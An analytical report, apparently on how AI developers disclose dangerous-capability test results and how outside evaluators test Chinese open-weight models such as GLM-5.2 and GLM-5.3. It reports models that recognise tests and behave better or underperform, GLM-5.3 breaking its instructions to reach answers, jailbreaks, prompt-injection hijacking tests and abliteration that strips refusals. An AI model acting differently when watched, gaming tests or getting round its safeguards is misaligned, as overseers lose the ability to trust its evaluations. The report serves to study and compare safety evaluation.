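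Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the comparison counts only 23. For 16 of these, at least one report partly satisfied the item, and for eight, at least one report fully satisfied it. No report came close to that combined total on any one test. OpenAI covered 11 of the 20 applicable items for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic covered at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

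None of the reports met the remaining seven items. They had no sample questions and no full account of elicitation, and they didn't specify what evidence would prove their conclusions about the model wrong. That last omission is probably the most serious, because a company that hasn't specified this can interpret almost any score as support for the conclusion it prefers.

OpenAI's report shows how a test's format can mislead readers. On a test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when asked to pick a single correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, which would explain why it showed no difference between the models. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio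 published its recommendation only later, but readers got no warning that the format might matter.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it was better than them but not whether its capabilities were cause for concern. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

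Anthropic's report included a test with 33 private questions about biological weapons but didn't print any of them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether answering them required facts anyone could look up or difficult planning. With only 33 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±17 percentage points, assuming the questions are a random sample of what an attacker needs to know. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with any dangerous parts removed, which would help readers without giving away the test.

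Their scoring required judgement. Two of the three scorers assessed most tests independently, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the results were final. McCaslin, one of the scorers, had helped to write STREAM, the standard they applied. A larger limitation is that STREAM measures how well a test is described, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly.

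Developers have since published more of these details. OpenAI's September 2026 card for Astra gives the number of questions, the expert mark and the effect of refusals for each of its four troubleshooting sets. In collecting evidence for its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described some of their elicitation methods, such as software tools or repeated attempts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, Google DeepMind referred readers to a report on an older model for much of the detail. xAI mentioned only that it had tested with safeguards removed. The institute found nothing on elicitation from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

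### How firmly frameworks commit a company

Missing test results are more suspicious when a company's safety framework promised specific tests than when its promises were vague.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found many vague promises. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

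A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

Transparency is one of six topics under risk governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and culture. Governance has the highest ceiling and the widest gap. One likely reason is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, though few had done so, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still new. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

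Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that had no measurable meaning. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors' risk, so one company's lower standard could give the others a reason to lower theirs. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Outsiders can't easily tell such a change from a sensible update unless the company publishes a record of its revisions.

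The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison with nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their rules. Stelling and colleagues scored only whether the document contained a commitment, not its quality or whether the company kept it, so a company with a poor framework may still test carefully.

The Future of Life Institute also put Anthropic first when it graded frameworks in July 2026. Its own reviewers chose the grades, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so the two results are not fully independent.

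### The count of Chinese releases

Audits of published documents leave out companies that have published none. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, instead listed models first and then looked for results. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

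SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of 857 releases (3.6%). Only nine of these results, covering 1.1% of all releases, were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with general statements too vague to count.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. They accepted a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not a general claim that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

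This definition of a safety result is broad enough to include a toxicity score, which does not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The number of releases with a dangerous-capability result is therefore probably well below 31. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. This finding is more relevant to severe harm than the 3.6% figure, but a company that published results on two of the three dangers would still not meet the criterion.

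The total of 857 is also broad, because it includes 116 research models and counts each size of a model separately. A company that releases a flagship model with nine smaller versions and publishes results only for the flagship has a disclosure rate of 10%. A company that releases a single model and publishes the same results has a rate of 100%, though both have revealed as much about their strongest model. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by these percentages.

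Counting families of models instead of individual releases could raise the overall figure considerably. If the 857 releases came in families of five and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, 18% of families would have a result. The real figure depends on how the models are grouped. Many of the releases must also date from before or soon after March 2023, when OpenAI published its GPT-4 card and few companies anywhere reported tests for severe dangers.

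There is still a good argument for counting model sizes separately. A smaller version may be easier to jailbreak than the flagship, so the flagship's refusal results don't necessarily apply to it. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a smaller version is usually less capable, so the flagship's results give a rough upper limit on what it can do.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't be used to tell how much more often they publish. American developers would probably score higher, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish cards for major models, but the same rules would lower their scores too. A card that covers only the largest of several model sizes would count once.

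American companies also leave many standard safety tests out of their reports. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, found that most frontier developers regularly published capability scores but not comparable results on safety, fairness, security or factuality. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks the survey tracked.

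Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured publication, not internal testing. The nine companies would have published results for 36% of the models they tested if they had tested a tenth of their models, and for 3.6% if they had tested all of them. The count therefore doesn't show whether the companies rarely test or withhold nearly all their results.

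### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies across countries. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

The table gives each company's overall score, where an A is worth 4.0, and its grades in the two areas closest to disclosure. The last column shows which of five dangers the institute found tests for in the company's published material: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, and manipulation of people.

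| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Published tests for the graded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | All five |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− | All but manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B− | All five |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | All but manipulation |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | One cyber score |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D | None |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | All but AI research |
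| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | None |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | None |

The risk assessment grade is the better guide to capability disclosure. The institute took most of its evidence from model cards and other public documents, so a company that tests in secret looks much the same as one that doesn't test.

The index's information sharing area is only partly about disclosing dangerous capabilities. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), whether it has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company can therefore lose marks without withholding any test results. Five companies, including Z.ai, returned the survey, but for the first time since the index began, xAI did not.

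The overall score can also mislead readers about disclosure. xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but it published results for biology, cyber, deception and sycophancy, while the other two published almost nothing on these dangers. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, which is a serious failing but not a failure to disclose. xAI's card still had large gaps, and it did not assign the model a risk level under the company's own framework.

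Z.ai's one reported cyber score was GLM-5's 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, but the case is borderline because the score is a specific result about a dangerous skill and also advertises the model. According to CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, Z.ai reported no results for the later GLM-5.2 on benchmarks that test how well an AI agent resists attackers.

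The leading companies got only a C+ for risk assessment. None of them had run an uplift trial on the model the institute graded, although Anthropic had run trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the graded Opus 4.7. Almost none had an independent expert review their safety evaluations. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

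### Country, company or open weights

The index offers a rough way to check whether a company's country explains how much it publishes. The table converts letter grades to numbers and averages them for each group. It also gives the American average without the three leaders.

| Measure | Five American-owned companies | Meta and xAI only | Three Chinese companies | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
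| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The company matters more than the country for overall safety practice. The American and Chinese averages differ by 1.04 points, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ by 2.01. Without the three leaders, the American lead over the Chinese companies falls to about a quarter of a point, and Mistral scores below every Chinese company.

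The Future of Life Institute had found a similar divide in December 2025, when two American and three Chinese companies were well behind the leaders. Over the next six months, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, also American, fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the same pattern in third-party safety tests, where most of the gap between American and Chinese models disappears when OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. But in the institute's overall scores, leaving out those two closes less than half the gap, and Google DeepMind accounts for much of the rest.

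In risk assessment, by contrast, every American-owned company got at least a D−, and every other company got an F. Chinese rules or official attitudes can't fully explain this, because Mistral, which is French, also got an F. China also doesn't seem to prevent all publication about AI risk, since Concordia AI, an organisation based there, publishes risk scores for 47 models in Chinese and English. But Concordia has less to lose, because it isn't a developer reporting on its own product.

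Open weights are another possible explanation, since all four companies with an F are known for releasing open-weight models. A developer can't withdraw a model once people have copies, so publishing a dangerous result may expose the developer to more criticism without letting it fix the problem. It could also claim that outsiders are free to run their own tests, but that would be a poor excuse because they can test only after release, when attackers already have access to the model.

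Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations, because the four companies with an F are all owned outside the United States and associated with open weights. SemiAnalysis recorded whether the weights of each of its 857 models were available, so its data could help. If open weights discourage disclosure, Chinese companies should publish results more often for their closed models than for open models of similar ability.

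Market position overlaps with both explanations, because the three leading companies sell to businesses and governments that can ask about safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society reports that basic text services earn Chinese developers little at home and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. If foreign customers begin to ask for test results, the Chinese companies that depend most on those customers would probably be the first to publish more.

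Chinese companies also get some credit in the index for following the law, so the overall scores combine legal compliance with voluntary effort. In the December 2025 edition, reviewers praised China's binding requirements for content labelling and incident reporting, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. If the index measured voluntary publication alone, the Chinese companies would probably be further behind.

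### DeepSeek's published and unpublished tests

DeepSeek received an F, but it is harder to classify than that because it has published some unfavourable safety results. It released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation with its *Nature* paper on the model that September, after customers had been using R1 for about eight months.

DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. A company publishing only to advertise its products would have left this out. Peer review may have helped, since journal referees can ask for results a company would not otherwise publish.

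DeepSeek claimed that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. Lingua Sinica was sceptical, because its own jailbreaks still worked on the company's website. Even an effective website filter would not apply to copies of R1 that people run on their own machines. The jailbreak rate measures how easily people can get past the model's refusals, not how much the answers would help them carry out an attack.

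DeepSeek has published less about its later models. It released V3.2 without any documented safety testing, according to the LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*. The Future of Life Institute looked for published tests of V4 on five dangers and found none. According to Arab48, DeepSeek does say in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

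The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks, the severe dangers associated with the most advanced AI, and had kept the results private. If so, the absence of published results for V3.2 and V4 is weak evidence that DeepSeek didn't test them. It could have withheld results because they were alarming, because it found nothing and saw no benefit in saying so, or because it decided that publishing anything about severe dangers would cause trouble.

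The report also bears on Dye's theory, in which evidence that a company has run tests makes its silence more damaging. DeepSeek released V4 without publishing results on dangerous capabilities, even after the press had reported on its internal tests. This is slight evidence against the idea that DeepSeek stayed quiet only because outsiders were unsure whether it had run tests. But a press report is much weaker than proof, and this one doesn't show whether DeepSeek tested V4.

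DeepSeek's technical papers and downloadable weights give researchers a great deal to study, but they can't replace a record of which danger tests the company ran and how hard it tried to make the model succeed at them. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, first published in October 2023, measures how much companies reveal about how their models are made and used, including training data and computing power. A developer can earn credit on such measures for explaining how it built a model without showing whether the model is dangerous.

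DeepSeek also has less commercial reason than most developers to fill this gap. Asia Society describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and says investors value it largely as a national champion they expect the state to support. Customers who want safety results have little influence over a company that doesn't depend on their money.

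## What outside evaluators find, including where developers are silent

Outside evaluators can test a model even when its developer publishes no results. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, its open-weight model released in June 2026, but government institutes, a non-profit and several security companies soon tested it. In some ways they could examine it more thoroughly than models from companies that publish long system cards, because anyone could download GLM-5.2's weights.

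### What a tester can learn at each level of access

The weakest form of access is the public interface, where a tester sends prompts and reads the replies like any customer. If the model gives no useful answer, the tester often can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. SaferAI, the non-profit that also graded companies' frameworks, had this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

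Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it as often as they like, retrain it, study its internal activity and read the probability it assigns to an answer. If a model gives a correct one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can read the probabilities can find this out in one try, while a tester who sees only replies will need about 1,000 on average.

Developers grant early access, and they can also switch off their filters, supply a helpful-only model and share their own results. Early access is the only kind that lets outsiders influence the decision to release a closed model.

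| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the finished product treats customers and resists jailbreaks | The model's full ability, and anything about it before release |
| Downloaded weights | What the model can do once someone removes its refusals or retrains it | Training data, the developer's own tests, and any filters on its own service |
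| Early access with safeguards off, plus information | What the model can do before release, and whether the developer's claims hold up | Whatever the developer withholds or changes after the test |

Evaluators who lack one kind of access to a model can't fully make up for it with another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A tester who can only send prompts will struggle to find one, even with a complete description of the training data.

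Testers also need time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but Charnock and colleagues note that rushed testers rarely manage to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

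### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, notes that the company reported no results for cyber ability, safeguards, or resistance to attacks on AI agents. The assessment gives figures for all three.

CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. To check its setup, it repeated two of Z.ai's published science and mathematics tests and got matching results. It then ran ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from crashing the program to running its own code. CAISI also used hard capture-the-flag challenges and PortBench, a private programming test in which a model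 rewrites a tool in another language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture the flag | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

CAISI's main finding on cyber capabilities was that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Opus 4.6 isn't in the table of scores, because the comparison comes from a statistical model that CAISI fitted to results from several benchmarks. Each AI model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

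CAISI's charts adjust this scale so that a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance on a task to 91%. This method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, and the scores suggest that they aren't. GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but at least level with it on the capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 may likewise be better than Opus 4.6 at some kinds of attack and worse at others.

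Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with an attack depended on how CAISI worded the request. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with an obviously malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, but it never refused while working on ten ExploitBench tasks. An attacker who doesn't mention the purpose of an exploit can therefore get help without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

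Z.ai also published no results on hijacking, where its model did well in CAISI's tests. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was processing, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI tailored its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones. Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who assumes that any missing result is a bad one, would have judged Z.ai too harshly here. The company may not have run such a test.

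CAISI's scores probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do with GLM-5.2, because CAISI didn't retrain the model or remove its refusals. The model's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24% in another comparison CAISI published two weeks later. The first score had a stated standard error of 0.9 points, so chance alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation for the rise, and small changes in the test set-up may have contributed.

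### How far Chinese open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks in the same month and reached a similar conclusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

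The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. A data analyst could solve some of them, while eight would need an expert with at least ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind was the cyber range. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even when it was new. DeepSeek was therefore probably more than seven months behind on long attacks, so the headline range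 understates its lag.

Irregular, the security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern, with the model doing best on short technical tasks.

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous if it costs very little to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus attempt therefore cost as much as 71 DeepSeek attempts. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^71, or 76%. Cheap repeated attempts matter less against a real company, where failures may alert someone, than on AISI's ranges, which have no defenders.

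AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. Later tests suggest that one open-weight model matched them quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, describes Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, as having strong abilities like those of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. The gap for this skill was therefore about four months, the low end of AISI's estimate.

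Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did not get that close when the British and American institutes tested it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

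The Kimi K3 test is unusual because its results came out before the model's weights were due. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, which gave anyone worried about the model a few days' warning before it became impossible to withdraw. Testing this early limited the institutes to a small selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

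### What SaferAI and the security companies add

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as cyber and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. This is probably compatible with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests, since CAISI also saw no refusals when it gave the model a technical task without stating a malicious purpose.

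SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps anyone with harmful requests may do more harm than a stronger one that refuses them. Capability scores alone don't show this difference, so an assessment of an open-weight model also needs to test how easily people can misuse it.

Security companies moved faster than the institutes, but their findings were less consistent. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within ten days of GLM-5.2's release, the firms Graphistry and Semgrep had found that it performed on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI thought it was significantly weaker than the best closed models. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tests measured different skills, since finding a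 flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. Either result alone would mislead a reader about how close the model was to the leading ones.

### Testing inside China

Some Chinese evaluators publish results for named models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, released its first large risk report in July 2025. It covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

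The laboratory's framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, has two thresholds for each area. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red line marks a danger the laboratory considers intolerable, and development or deployment of a model that crosses it should stop. The lines depend on where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

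In the 2025 report, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached much the same position about their own models that year.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February with harder cyber scenarios and new tests of AI agents. It covers five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons, so it does not provide a recent Chinese assessment of the risk from these weapons.

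Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests released models from several countries for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control dangers. It gives each named model a score that combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards can therefore score close to a powerful model with good ones, even though the two need different responses. The separate scores for abilities and safeguards are more useful.

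The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also assesses the safety of Chinese models. It has mostly published summaries covering groups of models. These can show that a problem is common without embarrassing any company, but customers can't use them to identify which model to avoid, and a developer with a poor result faces no public pressure to improve.

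Britain's AISI also publishes both results for named models and general trends. Its comparison names GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its work on more than 30 systems. The reports from Shanghai and Concordia show that a Chinese organisation can publish unfavourable safety results about named Chinese models. So if Chinese developers stay silent because of official pressure, that pressure must apply to them much more than to evaluators.

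### Where developers and outsiders measured the same thing

Outside tests are a good check on developers' honesty when evaluators and developers have measured the same ability. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. AISI found an unusually large jump, which supports that claim, as does CAISI's ExploitBench result, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of the later Opus 4.8. But AISI saw a jump of similar importance in GPT-5.5 in the same month. Anthropic's description was accurate, but readers who relied on it alone could have overestimated the company's lead.

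Outside testing supported GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating less strongly than OpenAI's own tests did, because Irregular never saw the model break into a fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because Irregular and OpenAI used different targets.

CAISI's results gave less support to Z.ai's claims about programming ability. The company placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had relied on standard coding benchmarks, whose answers may leak into a model's training data, whereas CAISI had kept its PortBench tasks private. For this reason, a private test can be more informative than a careful description of a public one.

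Z.ai did publish cyber results for its next model, and these have held up well so far. It claimed 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, so if Z.ai scored the test the same way, its figure implies that the two models are close. Anthropic's count of complete exploits also implies that they are close.

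Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those controls 64% to 100% of the time. They also altered the model through "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern that produces refusals and removes it from the weights. According to Kumari, the altered model refused less but could still do most of its normal work. Two more weeks of safety training would have done little to stop an attacker who could do this.

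Developers and outside evaluators thus agreed fairly well about what models could do in cyber tests, but less well about safeguards. This is consistent with the marketing explanation of disclosure, since a high cyber score helps sell a model and a weak safeguard doesn't. But there are only a few cases, almost all about cyber skills.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Clues can include an unusually tidy task, company names that sound invented, or questions that resemble a benchmark from the training data. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately perform worse.

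Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, it will misbehave in 4% of all tests. If its successor recognises 80%, the figure falls to 2%. The successor appears twice as safe, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed.

This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A working exploit proves that the model can build one, whatever it believed about the situation, but a failure may only mean that the model didn't try. Low scores and good behaviour, which developers cite to show that a model is safe, therefore deserve the most suspicion.

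Having an outsider repeat a test doesn't solve this problem, because the model may recognise both versions as tests. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo had this concern about Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator is strong evidence against a mistake or a dishonest report, but only weak evidence that the model behaves well when no one is checking. Developers have an advantage because they can compare test results with real conversations, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. Outsiders with the weights can look for internal signs that the model has recognised the test, but those using the public interface can do little except write more realistic tasks.

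Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's test of GLM-5.3. The model succeeded in 3 of 13 attack scenarios, but in separate exercises it broke its instructions to reach the answer, and code it had memorised could also distort its score. A tester who checks only the final answer will count this as skill, so someone has to read how the model got there, which takes far longer than running the test.

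### Whether a rival government's tests are neutral

CAISI is part of the American government, which is competing with China over AI. A Chinese developer could reasonably object that it has an interest in showing that Chinese models are inferior and unsafe. CAISI chooses which models to test, which benchmarks to use and which results to put first. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes a chart of American and Chinese progress that isn't needed to judge whether one model is dangerous.

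One of CAISI's comparisons does favour American companies. CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with the filters that customers encounter, but it tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as people who download it would run it. The comparison is fair for judging the downloaded model but is weak evidence about Z.ai's own service, which might block more requests. CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service could give different results.

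Even so, the main cyber finding is hard to dismiss as propaganda, because other evaluators reached much the same conclusion using different tests. AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had also reported that its ExploitBench score more than doubled. CAISI also published results favorable to GLM-5.2, including its resistance to hijacking.

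Britain and Japan are American allies, and AISI has worked directly with CAISI, so their agreement is less reassuring than a Chinese institute's would be. A Chinese check would be easy to arrange for open-weight models. ExploitBench is public, so Shanghai AI Laboratory or Z.ai itself could run it on the same weights and publish any disagreement. Nobody outside CAISI can do this with its biology questions, its hijacking test or PortBench, because they are private. A sceptical reader therefore has more reason to trust the ExploitBench results than the finding that GLM-5.2 answers too many sensitive biology questions.

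Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 has a commercial version of the same problem. In its post, Anthropic contrasts Z.ai's weak safeguards with its own stronger ones and defends its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but Anthropic chose the attacks and has had years to prepare its own models. The capability result is more believable, since a company gains little by announcing that a free competitor almost equals one of its flagship models.

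### How far outside testing can replace disclosure

Outside testing works best for open-weight models after release. Several independent tests of GLM-5.2's cyber skills now have published methods and results, which are better evidence than a figure in Z.ai's own model card would have been.

Outside evaluation usually comes late. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model became available to download. The published document includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it appeared at least a month after the release. A late warning still lets the developer of a closed model add filters or withdraw the product, but for an open-weight model it can only help defenders prepare.

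Evaluators also have to choose what to test. AISI studied more than 30 systems in two years, while nine Chinese developers alone have released 857 models since 2021. The institutes sensibly concentrate on the strongest models and on cyber skills, which they can measure fairly well. As a result, outsiders have published much less about whether Chinese models could help with biological weapons, and very little about sycophancy.

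Outsiders learn some facts only if the developer reveals them. The public learned about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 from the company's own risk report. No outside test can measure how much of a company's research is now done by AI, because that requires records of staff time and computing power. Only the developer knows which tests it ran before release, what it decided to ignore, and whether it changed the model afterwards.

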